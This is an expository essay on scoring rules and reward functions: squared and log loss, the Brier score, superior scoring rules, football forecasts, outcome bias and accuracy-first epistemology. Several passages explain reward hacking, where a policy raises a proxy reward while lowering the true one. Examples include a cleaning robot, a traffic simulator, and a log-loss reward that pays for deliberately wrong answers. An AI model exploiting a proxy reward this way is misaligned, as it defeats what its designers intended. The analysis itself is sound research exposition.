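# When One Bad Case Counts Against a Reward Function: Single Counterexamples and Expected-Value Properties

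## What do a scoring rule and a reward function promise?

A scoring rule is a function that grades a reported probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare weather forecasts, medical statisticians use them to check risk models, and machine-learning researchers have begun to train language models on them. A reward function similarly assigns a number to what an agent does, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that scores higher. Critics of either kind of function tend to cite a single case in which a bad answer scored well or a good answer scored badly. How much such a case proves depends on what the function was supposed to guarantee, which critics and defenders often don't state.

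Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, another puts it at 40%, and the day turns out dry. Squared loss is the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so the 70% forecast scores 0.49 and the 40% forecast scores 0.16. Lower is better, so the 40% forecast wins. But if it rains on seven in ten days like this one, 70% was exactly right. The worse forecast then received the better score, though this one result doesn't show that something is wrong with the rule.

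(The Brier score, named after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, adds up these squared gaps over all the possible outcomes. For a yes/no event that doubles every number and changes no comparison, and many authors drop the second term.)

### Proper scoring rules

The *expected score* of a report is the average of its score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The score here is a penalty, so lower is better. With a 70% chance of rain, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 40% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30. The 70% report is better on average, even though it scores worse if it doesn't rain.

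A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting what the forecaster believes gives the best expected score, whatever that belief is, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy (1968) and the idea at least to Good (1952). They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most later work writes scores as losses, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, so converting between the two means flipping the sign.

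Squared loss is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let q be the probability of the event and p the report. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not happen and the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² turns the right-hand side into

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance, and zero only when the outcome is certain. The report affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other. In the rain example, the two terms for the rival are 0.21 and 0.3² = 0.09, which add up to the 0.30 above.

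The Brier score penalizes small lies only slightly. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, observes that missing the true probability by 0.1 raises the expected score by only 0.01, whatever that probability is. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes 0.6 but announces 0.65, which raises the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.2425. The difference is small, but it favors the honest report. Under an improper rule, such as the absolute difference between the announced probability and the outcome, the same lie would lower the expected loss.

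If q is the actual frequency of the event, the result concerns accuracy. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, describes two people who forecast a long series of independent, identical events, one with the right probability and one with a wrong probability. In the long run, the first has the lower average loss. If q is instead what the forecaster believes, the result concerns honesty. Given her belief, she cannot expect to gain by announcing any other probability, even if that belief is badly mistaken. In both cases, the result does not predict who will have the lower loss on a given day.

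Strict propriety requires results like the one on the dry day. Suppose that 70% scored at least as well as 40% whether or not it rained. A forecaster who believed 40% could then announce 70% and expect to score no worse, which strict propriety forbids. So 40% must score better in one of the two outcomes. That outcome must be the dry one, because 70% has to be the better report for a forecaster who believes 70%. Predd and colleagues prove more generally that, under a continuous, strictly proper rule, if a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability, no different set scores at least as well in every possible outcome.

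### Policies, proxy rewards and true rewards

A forecaster picks a number, while an agent in reinforcement learning picks actions, often many in a row. The agent's *policy* is its rule, possibly random, for choosing actions or answers. A trained language model is a policy because it fixes a probability for each answer it might give to a prompt. The *return* of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted, and the *expected return* of a policy is the average return over all the runs it might produce. For a model that gives one answer and gets one reward, this is the average reward over prompts and sampled answers. Standard training is designed to raise that average, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains.

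The *true reward* is the one the designer wanted, and the *proxy reward* is the one the computer calculates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. Switching from the second behaviour to the first raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, which is roughly what researchers mean by reward hacking.

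A scoring rule can be part of a reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give an answer and a confidence c. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared loss on c. If the answer has probability s of being correct, the derivation above gives an expected reward of s − s(1 − s) − (c − s)², which simplifies to s² − (c − s)². Their theorem has two parts, that the best c is s and that among answers with honest confidences the best is the one most likely to be correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the model reached 62.1% accuracy, against 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the first model and 0.37 for the second.

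Single cases still look odd under this reward. An answer with a 90% chance of being right and an honest stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81 if it turns out to be wrong, while a poor guess with a 30% chance and an honest stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.51 if it turns out to be right.

### Pointwise, average and incentive claims

Someone who defends a scoring rule or a reward function may mean any of three claims, which differ in what the word "every" applies to.

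A *pointwise claim* covers every case. Two examples are "a right answer always outscores a wrong one" and "the more accurate probability always gets the lower loss". One scored case can refute such a claim. The dry day refutes the second claim for squared loss, though nobody who has worked through the algebra would make it. Some pointwise claims are true. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², which is never negative, and a wrong answer earns −c², which is never positive, so a right answer never scores below a wrong one.

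An *average claim* is a claim that the mean score tracks quality over a stated population of cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations. In Hoessly's example, perfect forecasts have an expected loss of 0.09 for events with a 10% chance and 0.16 for events with a 20% chance. The gap of 0.07 reflects no difference in skill, yet it is seven times the expected loss added by missing the true probability by 0.1.

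Refuting a claim about an average takes a fairly large, representative sample. Hoessly simulated events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Perfect forecasts had a median loss of 0.167, and forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median loss of 0.179. But with 300 events per run, the middle 95% of losses ran from 0.144 to 0.190 for the perfect forecasts and from 0.156 to 0.203 for the others, so in a comparison between two separate runs, the worse forecasts could easily have had the lower loss.

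Collecting more bad cases does not help if someone chose them for being bad. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal predictions. Across all observations, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On only the highest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster. The selection caused this reversal, because anyone who always predicts high does well on observations that turn out high. The remedy in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted and then average the outcomes within each group.

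An *incentive claim* is about which report or behaviour has the best expected score. For a scoring rule, the claim is that, under any belief q, announcing any report p has an expected loss at least as high as announcing q. Refuting it takes one belief and one misreport whose expected loss, averaged over all outcomes, is lower than that of the honest report. For a reward function, the claim is that, for any two policies, the one with the higher expected proxy return does not have the lower expected true return. Refuting it takes one pair of policies that violates this, such as the robot that cleans the attic and the robot that cleans the other two rooms.

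A single counterexample can refute an incentive claim, just as it can refute a pointwise one. The dry day doesn't refute the claim about squared loss, because it is only one outcome and the claim is about the average over both. A critic would have to name a belief p at which some dishonest report q has a lower expected loss than the honest one. No such belief exists, because the term (p − q)² is positive whenever q differs from p.

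A single counterexample does refute a version of Damani and colleagues' reward that replaces the squared loss with log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it is also strictly proper. But an answer with an even chance of being right, honestly labelled 0.5, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, labelled 0, has a reward of 0. A model would therefore do better to give deliberately wrong answers. Damani and colleagues point out this flaw and limit their theorem to bounded scoring rules because of it.

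| Claim | What it states | What refutes it | Does the dry day refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | In every case the better answer gets the better score | One scored case | Yes |
| Average | Over a stated population, the mean score tracks quality | A representative sample from that population | No |
| Incentive | The wanted report or behaviour has the best expected score | A belief with a profitable misreport, or a pair of policies in the wrong order | No |

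An average claim about a reward function can be true while an incentive claim about it is false. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by an average claim, that it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, which is the sort of behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Optimising a policy for average speed broke that correlation and made commutes worse than under the base policy.

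A pointwise claim does not guarantee an incentive claim either. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly. But a policy that tosses a fair coin between the worst and best outcomes has a higher true return than one that always reaches the middle outcome (1.5 against 1) and a lower proxy return (1.5 against 2). Skalse and colleagues give a similar example with an agent that walks along a line. Checking answers one at a time, however thoroughly, would never reveal this fault, because it lies in the spacing of the rewards.

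### Why a single outcome persuades

If the dry day has so little bearing on squared loss, we need to explain why it seems persuasive. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) studied how people judge decisions once they know the outcome. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that should relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds, and Baron and Hershey had told them to judge the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the 140 matched pairs of ratings, students rated the decision higher after a success in 44.3% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9.3%; the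 rest were ties. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

A later experiment with 40 students used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which left no hidden information for them to infer, as students might have done with the medical stories. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

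Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of them, unlike the students, thought the outcome should count. Even the 44 who thought it should not count rated the decision higher on average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

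None of these experiments involved scoring rules, so applying their results here is an inference. Still, the dry day is like the failed bypass in that a sound choice at known odds was followed by the less likely result. Someone who judges the surgeon more harshly for the failure will probably do the same to the 70% forecast, and then to the rule under which that forecast scores best on average.

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who knows less than the decision maker did can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, because the result gives the judge information about odds they cannot see. The same reasoning applies to scoring functions, but it separates squared loss from most of the rewards used to train AI systems. Anyone can compute the expected squared loss of any report at any belief, so one dry day adds nothing to what we can learn from the formula. There is no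 such formula for a reward model, which is a neural network that has learned to grade answers from human judgements. If a reward model absurdly overrates one answer, that is evidence of error, although it doesn't show how common such answers are or whether training would steer a policy towards them.

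## Why can an honest scoring rule give the worse-looking forecast the better score?

The dry day had only two possible outcomes. When there are three or more, a strictly proper rule can give a better score to a forecast that gave the highest probability to a wrong outcome than to one that gave it to the right outcome. Researchers have at least twice published such examples as evidence of a defect in the standard rules, once for machine-learning classifiers and once for football forecasts. Both times the critics judged the forecasts by a single result, so their examples don't show that the rules reward dishonesty. Some of the examples do raise a fair question about which honest rule to use.

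### A right pick with a worse score

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, consider an item that belongs to class 2 of three possible classes. Forecast A gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. Forecast B gives them 0.51, 0.49 and 0. If we take a forecast's pick to be the class with the highest probability, A picks correctly and B does not. Their Brier scores are

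A: 0.33² + 0.66² + 0.33² = 0.653

B: 0.51² + 0.51² + 0² = 0.520

Lower scores are better, so B wins. B also has the lower log loss, 0.71 compared with 1.08, because it gave the correct class a higher probability. Ahmadian and colleagues object that a correct decision should always score better than a wrong one, and that a metric without this property may lead people to select the wrong model.

But A is almost the forecast that someone who knew nothing would give, and its top class leads by only one percentage point. B rules out class 3 and gives class 2 nearly even odds. Which forecast is better depends on how often each class occurs in cases like this one.

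Suppose that B's probabilities are the true ones. With several outcomes, the expected Brier score of a report p under true probabilities q is

1 − Σq² + Σ(p − q)²,

which extends the yes/no formula derived earlier. For B the last sum is zero, so its expected score is 1 − 0.51² − 0.49² = 0.500. For A the last sum is 0.18² + 0.15² + 0.33² = 0.164, which brings its expected score to 0.664. If A's probabilities are the true ones instead, A has an expected score of 0.667 and B has 0.830. The honest report wins by 0.164 either way, so the example doesn't reveal a profitable misreport.

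The example needs at least three classes. In a yes/no case, a forecast picks the right outcome when it gives that outcome more than half the probability. Its Brier score is then always below 0.5, while a wrong pick always scores above 0.5. Ahmadian (2026) shows in *Minimal Superior Penalties* that the two ranges overlap with c > 2 classes. A right pick can score almost as badly as (c − 1)/c when the forecast is almost uniform, and a wrong pick can score almost as well as 0.5 when the forecast divides its probability nearly evenly between the correct class and one other. For three classes the overlap runs from 0.500 to 0.667. Forecasts A and B lie close to its two ends, so the example is nearly the most extreme that the Brier score allows with three classes.

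### Adding a penalty for the wrong pick

Ahmadian and colleagues call a scoring rule *superior* if every forecast with the right pick scores better than every forecast with the wrong pick. This property is pointwise, so a single pair of forecasts, A and B, is enough to show that the Brier score lacks it. They propose adding a fixed penalty whenever the pick is wrong. The penalty equals the worst score that a right pick can receive, which is (c − 1)/c for the Brier score and log c for log loss, where c is the number of classes. With three classes the Brier penalty is 0.667, so B's score rises from 0.520 to 1.187 and A now has the better (lower) score.

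The repaired rule is still strictly proper. The penalty is a multiple of 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one. The expected 0–1 loss from picking a class is one minus the probability of that class, so the best pick is the most probable class, which is the pick an honest report gives. Therefore no misreport can lower the expected penalty, although many leave it unchanged. Any misreport raises the expected Brier score, so it raises the expected total.

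In the example, if B's probabilities are true, reporting B incurs the penalty 49% of the time and has an expected total of 0.826. Reporting A incurs it 51% of the time and has an expected total of 1.004. B is still the better report, though it still scores worse than A whenever class 2 occurs. The penalty also makes the score oddly sensitive to small changes. When class 2 occurs, moving two percentage points in forecast B from class 1 to class 2 would lower its Brier score only from 0.520 to 0.480, but would lower its penalised score from 1.187 to 0.480.

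Ahmadian's 2026 paper corrects the proof that he and his co-authors gave in 2024, which wrongly assumed that the penalty doesn't change an honest forecaster's expected score. An honest forecaster is penalized whenever a class other than the most probable one comes up. If the forecaster believes the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this adds 0.333 to the expected score. The theorem still holds because the expected penalty for a dishonest forecaster is at least as large.

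The same paper finds that the published penalty is larger than it needs to be. To separate right picks from wrong ones, a penalty only has to cover the overlap between the two ranges, whose width is

(c − 1)/c − 1/2 = (c − 2)/(2c).

The smallest penalty needed is 0.167 for three classes, so the published penalty is 4.00 times as large as necessary. For twenty classes, the smallest penalty needed is 0.450, and the published one is 2.11 times as large.

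The code released with the 2024 paper counts a tied forecast as correct if the right class is among those tied for first place, so a forecaster who gives every class the same probability never incurs the penalty. For someone who again believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.620 and an expected penalty of 0.333, or 0.953 in total. Reporting one third for each class has a lower expected total of 0.667. Under this treatment of ties, the repaired rule rewards a misreport, which the original Brier score never did.

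Counting every tie as wrong also fails. Someone who believes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would always incur the penalty for reporting that forecast, but could avoid it 40% of the time by slightly raising one of the tied numbers. Ahmadian instead breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, which keeps the rule strictly proper at any size of penalty. Any penalty above the minimum then separates right picks from wrong ones, but the minimum itself does not quite do so. He notes that trained networks almost never produce exact ties, so the flaw would not have affected the published experiments.

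Those experiments seemed to favour the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues trained neural networks on nine datasets, many of them motion-sensor recordings, and used each scoring rule to decide which version of a network to keep. They compared the results by macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that gives each class equal weight. On held-out data, the penalised Brier score led to a higher macro-F1 than the ordinary one in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.03 and 7.14 points out of 100.

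A penalty does two things at once, however. It guarantees that right picks outscore wrong ones, and it makes the metric count errors more heavily. According to Ahmadian, the code applied the penalty to a Brier score already divided by the number of classes. With ten classes this made the penalty effectively 9 instead of 0.9, so the metric ranked models almost entirely by their number of errors. (The pseudocode that he and his co-authors printed in 2024 divides the penalty as well, and doesn't have this problem.)

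Ahmadian's new experiment tried to separate the two effects. He trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten classes each, and varied only the penalty used to choose among saved versions of the same network. In the four settings hard enough to be informative, average macro-F1 was 0.633 with no penalty, 0.640 with a penalty just above the minimum, 0.648 with the published penalty and 0.653 with a penalty of 50. He had expected macro-F1 to level off once the penalty passed the minimum, but it kept rising. Meanwhile, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.194 to 0.248.

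The rise in macro-F1 may be noise. Over the eight settings in the original design, the published penalty beat the near-minimal one by 0.0036 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.0020 to 0.0092. On a further dataset with 47 classes, macro-F1 didn't rise. As a control, Ahmadian mixed the Brier score with the plain error rate, intending to count errors more heavily without guaranteeing that right picks score better than wrong ones. But the mixture turned out to be a rescaled version of the penalised rule, and every nonzero weight he tested was large enough to guarantee that order. The experiment therefore can't show that the guarantee caused any gain.

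If the rise past the minimum is real, the guarantee can't explain it, because every penalty above the minimum provides the same guarantee. Someone who mainly wants an accurate classifier could simply choose the version with the lowest error rate, which did about as well in this experiment as choosing with a very large penalty.

### Five football matches

Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, made a similar argument about football. They pointed out that the possible outcomes of a match are ordered from home win to draw to away win. If the home side leads by one goal, the visitors need one more goal for a draw and two for a win. They concluded that after a home win, a scoring rule should punish probability placed on an away win more than probability placed on a draw.

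They recommended the *ranked probability score*, which uses cumulative probabilities. For a football match, it compares the forecast probabilities of a home win and of a home win or a draw with what happened (1 if true, 0 if false), then averages the two squared differences. If the home team wins, any probability placed on a draw causes an error in only the first of these forecasts, while any placed on an away win causes an error in both.

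To test the rules, they invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and said which forecast a valid rule must give the better score. The table shows the versions of the matches used in later discussion. Probabilities are in the order home win, draw, away win. The first score in each pair is for the forecast they favoured, and lower scores are better.

| Match | Favoured forecast | Rival forecast | Result | Brier score | Log loss (base 2) | Ranked probability score |
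|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | Home win | 0 v 0.02 | 0 v 0.15 | 0 v 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Home win | 0.06 v 0.375 | 0.32 v 1.00 | 0.025 v 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Draw | 0.735 v 0.86 | 1.74 v 1.74 | 0.123 v 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | Home win | 0.245 v 0.245 | 0.74 v 0.74 | 0.091 v 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Home win | 0.304 v 0.24 | 0.81 v 0.74 | 0.097 v 0.100 |

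Only the ranked probability score agreed with Constantinou and Fenton on all five matches. They concluded that every earlier study of football forecasts had used an inadequate rule, and that researchers might have rejected good models as a result. The ranked probability score later became perhaps the most popular rule for football forecasts.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replied that nobody can say which forecast in each pair is better without knowing the probabilities behind the match. Match 1 looks like the easiest case for Constantinou and Fenton, since a forecast that was certain of the actual result seems unbeatable. But suppose that the true probabilities were 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the home side wins, certainty has a Brier score of 0 and the true probabilities have a score of 0.02. If the match is drawn, certainty scores 2 and the true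 probabilities score 1.62. The expected scores are

certainty of a home win: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.20

true probabilities: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

So the forecast that Constantinou and Fenton favoured is the worse one, even though it will get the better score nine times out of ten. It is also worse in expectation under their preferred rule, the ranked probability score, which is also strictly proper. Lower is better on that rule, and their forecast's expected score is 0.050, against 0.045 for the other. Their forecast does get the better ranked probability score after a home win, as they said it should, but that doesn't make it the better forecast.

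They considered match 5 the most controversial because the favoured forecast gave the actual result a lower probability than its rival did. They defended the choice with the example of a gambler who bets that the away side won't win, a bet with a 90% chance of winning under the favoured forecast and 80% under the rival. Wheatcroft answers that someone who wants forecasts for that bet should score the yes/no forecasts separately, since a system can be good at predicting away wins but poor at telling home wins from draws. He adds that a small change would reverse the verdict on match 5. If the favoured forecast moved three percentage points from the draw to the away win, its ranked probability score would rise to 0.101 and it would lose.

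### Which rule finds the true probabilities fastest?

All three rules favour the true probabilities in the long run, so Wheatcroft asked how many matches that takes under each rule. In his first simulation, he took the five pairs of forecasts one at a time. For each match, he randomly chose one forecast of the pair to be the truth and drew the result from it. A perfect forecaster always reported the true probabilities, and an imperfect one reported the other forecast. He then counted how often each rule gave the perfect forecaster the better average score.

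In the match 1 pair, the imperfect forecaster was certain of a home win, but each simulated match had a 5% chance of a draw. Under the Brier score, the imperfect forecaster's penalty for a draw is 0.38 larger than the perfect one's. The imperfect forecaster regains only 0.02 from a home win, so making up for one draw takes about 20 matches. The ranked probability score has the same ratio. Under log loss, the imperfect forecaster can never recover, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite. Log loss clearly did better than the other two rules on this pair in long series of matches. It also led at almost every series length for match 5 and by a small margin for match 2. For match 4, log loss and the Brier score did about equally well, and both were well ahead of the ranked probability score.

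The second simulation used probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches. Wheatcroft drew one set of probabilities as the truth and another, similar set as the imperfect forecast, with a limit on the average difference between them. When that limit was 0.01 or 0.025, log loss identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked probability score. At limits of 0.05 and 0.1, log loss still tended to do best, and the other two generally performed too similarly to rank.

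These results count against the idea that a scoring rule must get more information from each match because it uses more of the forecast. They are less useful for choosing between real forecasters, none of whom knows the true probabilities. Wheatcroft acknowledges this and mostly leaves the comparison of imperfect forecasts to future work.

### Misreading an average Brier score

Averaging over many cases prevents one lucky result from deciding a comparison, but people misread averages too. Hoessly lists five common mistakes in medical research. (The figures below count one squared gap per event.)

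Even a perfect model, one that reports every patient's true risk, can't score 0 if any of those risks lies strictly between 0 and 1. To score 0, a model must give every patient a probability of 0 or 1 and be right each time. A score of 0 is therefore more likely to be a sign of overfitting or of an error in the data than of a perfect model.

A worse forecast can also get a better score when the two forecasts are scored on different sets of cases. In Hoessly's simulations, where lower scores are better, osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking had a median score of 0.168, because osteoporosis was rarer (7% of people compared with 26%). This can happen even when the event is equally common in both sets. In two simulated populations where the event happened in half of cases, flawed forecasts scored 0.179 in one and perfect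 forecasts scored 0.200 in the other, because more of the true probabilities in the second population were close to one half.

A low score also doesn't establish that a model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Hoessly found the same median Brier score, 0.176, when every forecast was about 0.1 too high and when each was randomly 0.1 too high or too low. Only the first set overstated the average risk, by 0.095, and the Brier score alone didn't show this difference.

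The remaining two mistakes concern a popular benchmark, the score from giving everyone the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of the event. If 10% of patients have the event, that score is 0.09. A model that scores about the same can still be useful, though many researchers assume it isn't. Perfect osteoporosis forecasts beat the benchmark by a median of only 0.011 in samples of 1,000. A reasonable model can also score worse than the benchmark, which many researchers think is impossible. In samples of 300 patients with true risks spread evenly between 0% and 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse in 6% of runs.

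### Choosing among proper rules

Propriety determines which report has the best expected score, but not which of two wrong reports scores better. Different proper rules can rank the same two wrong reports differently, even in expectation, so the critics have a point here.

In Match 4, the two forecasts give a home win the same probability but divide the rest differently between a draw and an away win. The forecast that Constantinou and Fenton prefer has the better expected Brier score whenever a draw is more likely than an away win, and the better expected ranked probability score whenever the chance of an away win is below 20%. If the true probabilities are 0.70 for a home win, 0.12 for a draw and 0.18 for an away win, the ranked probability score favours that forecast, while the Brier score and log loss favour the other. Neither forecast is correct, and the rules would still rank them differently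 however much data we had.

Whether to use a rule that respects order depends on what the forecast is for. Constantinou and Fenton compare temperatures with lottery numbers. If the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees, someone choosing a coat would have been better off with a prediction of 9 than one of 49. If the winning lottery number is 10, choosing 9 is no better than choosing 49. Football could resemble either case, depending on who uses the forecast. A club that needs to avoid defeat may care mostly about the line between a draw and a loss, while a gambler betting on the exact result gains nothing from a near miss. The ranked probability score can also reward probability placed on an outcome that could not have happened. In match 5, even if a home win had been certain from the start, the score would have favoured the forecast that gave the home win less probability and the draw more.

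Wheatcroft prefers log loss because it is *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. With three or more outcomes, it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. He argues that we learn almost nothing from a home win about how likely a draw was, so the score should ignore the forecast probability of a draw. Forecasters still have reason to be careful about draws, because log loss depends on those probabilities whenever a draw occurs. Log loss is also easy to interpret, because a system whose average is lower by 1 in base 2 gave the actual results twice as much probability, in geometric mean, as the other system did.

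A local rule does leave out distinctions that may matter. It gives the two forecasts in match 4 the same score after a home win, and someone who cares about near misses could reasonably object.

The choice between bounded and unbounded penalties probably matters most for rare events. Some forecasters complain that the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of one in a thousand from a far smaller one. If the event happens, the Brier loss, counting one squared gap, is 0.998001 for a forecast of one in a thousand and 0.999998 for a forecast of one in a million, even though the second forecaster thought the event a thousand times less likely. Under log loss, which is unbounded, the losses are 6.9 and 13.8 using natural logarithms.

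This complaint still applies to expected scores. If the true chance is one in a thousand, reporting one in a million raises the expected Brier score by 0.1% and the expected log loss by about 75%. The honest report has the lower, and so better, expected score under both rules. But the Brier score barely penalises someone who badly understates the chance of a rare disaster, and it would take an enormous number of cases to reveal the difference between two forecasters.

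Hoessly gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The 0% forecast gets the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125 (lower is better). Under log loss, its expected penalty is infinite, while that of the 25% forecast is 0.40. The 25% forecast would probably be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to test for a dangerous disease, even though it is also wrong.

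Unbounded penalties have problems of their own. A program that rounds 0.0001 down to 0 will have an infinite average loss if the event ever happens, however good its other forecasts were. If a forecaster is paid by score, nobody can collect an infinite fine from them. Setting a floor under the reported probabilities avoids these problems, but someone has to decide how low the floor should be, and log loss no longer distinguishes between events whose probabilities fall below it.

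## If learning something true makes a score worse, is the score wrong?

The classification and football examples compared two forecasts of the same event, but philosophers have a similar objection about one person at two times. A scientist runs a sound experiment and correctly rules out a false theory, yet her Brier score gets worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, so she still has no reason to misreport what she believes. But some philosophers also use the score to measure how good a person's beliefs are, and a single case could be a stronger objection to that use.

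These philosophers work on accuracy-first epistemology. They hold that *credences*, or degrees of belief, are good, as far as knowledge goes, only to the extent that they are close to the truth. From this they try to derive two rules. *Probabilism* is the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability. *Conditionalization* is the rule that someone who learns a fact should drop the possibilities it excludes and scale up the rest in proportion. Both derivations need a formula for closeness to the truth, and the Brier score is the most popular choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two proposals from 2010 that single out the Brier score.

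### The argument from elimination

In 2016 the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argued that the Brier score can't do this job. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If evidence rules out a false hypothesis and leaves the others in the same proportions, the person's beliefs have improved.
2. In some cases of this kind, the Brier score gets worse.
3. So the Brier score doesn't measure how good a person's beliefs are.

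The second premise is simple arithmetic. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (Dunn 2018) repeats their example, in which someone has credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in three hypotheses and the first is true. Ruling out the third changes the credences to 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and the Brier score rises from 0.875 to 0.889 (lower is better).

The first premise is a judgement about what counts as progress. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, support it with a murder case in which the suspects are Tom, Dick and Harry, and Tom is guilty. A detective rules out Harry and learns nothing about the other two. Her credence that Dick is guilty rises, but only by the same factor as her credence that Tom is. It seems obvious to Lewis and Fallis that she is closer to the truth, or at least further from error.

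### The Michelson-Morley experiment

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. Their main example dates from 1887, when physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. If the Earth moved through a stationary ether, light should have had different speeds in different directions. Michelson and Morley looked for a difference and found none. Their result ruled out a stationary ether, but it was compatible with both an ether that the Earth drags along and the truth, that there is no ether.

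Suppose that a physicist of the time had credences of 0.04 in no ether, 0.48 in a dragged ether and 0.48 in a stationary one. After the experiment, she has about 0.08, 0.92 and 0. Her Brier score was

0.96² + 0.48² + 0.48² = 1.38

and is now about

0.92² + 0.92² + 0² = 1.69,

or 1.70 without the rounding. Her credence in the truth almost doubled, which reduced the first term by 0.07. But nearly all the credence that she took from the stationary ether went to the other false hypothesis, and this raised the rest of the score by 0.39.

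She had good reason to expect the opposite. We assume the experiment would have made her certain of a stationary ether if there had been one. The table gives her score in each of the three possible cases.

| What is true | Her credence in it beforehand | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ether | 0.04 | 1.38 | 1.70 |
| Dragged ether | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Stationary ether | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 |
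| Expected score, by her own credences | | 0.54 | 0.07 |

She gave the experiment a 96% chance of improving her score by about 0.5 and a 4% chance of making it worse by about 0.3. The experiment was therefore well worth running, even though it made her score worse.

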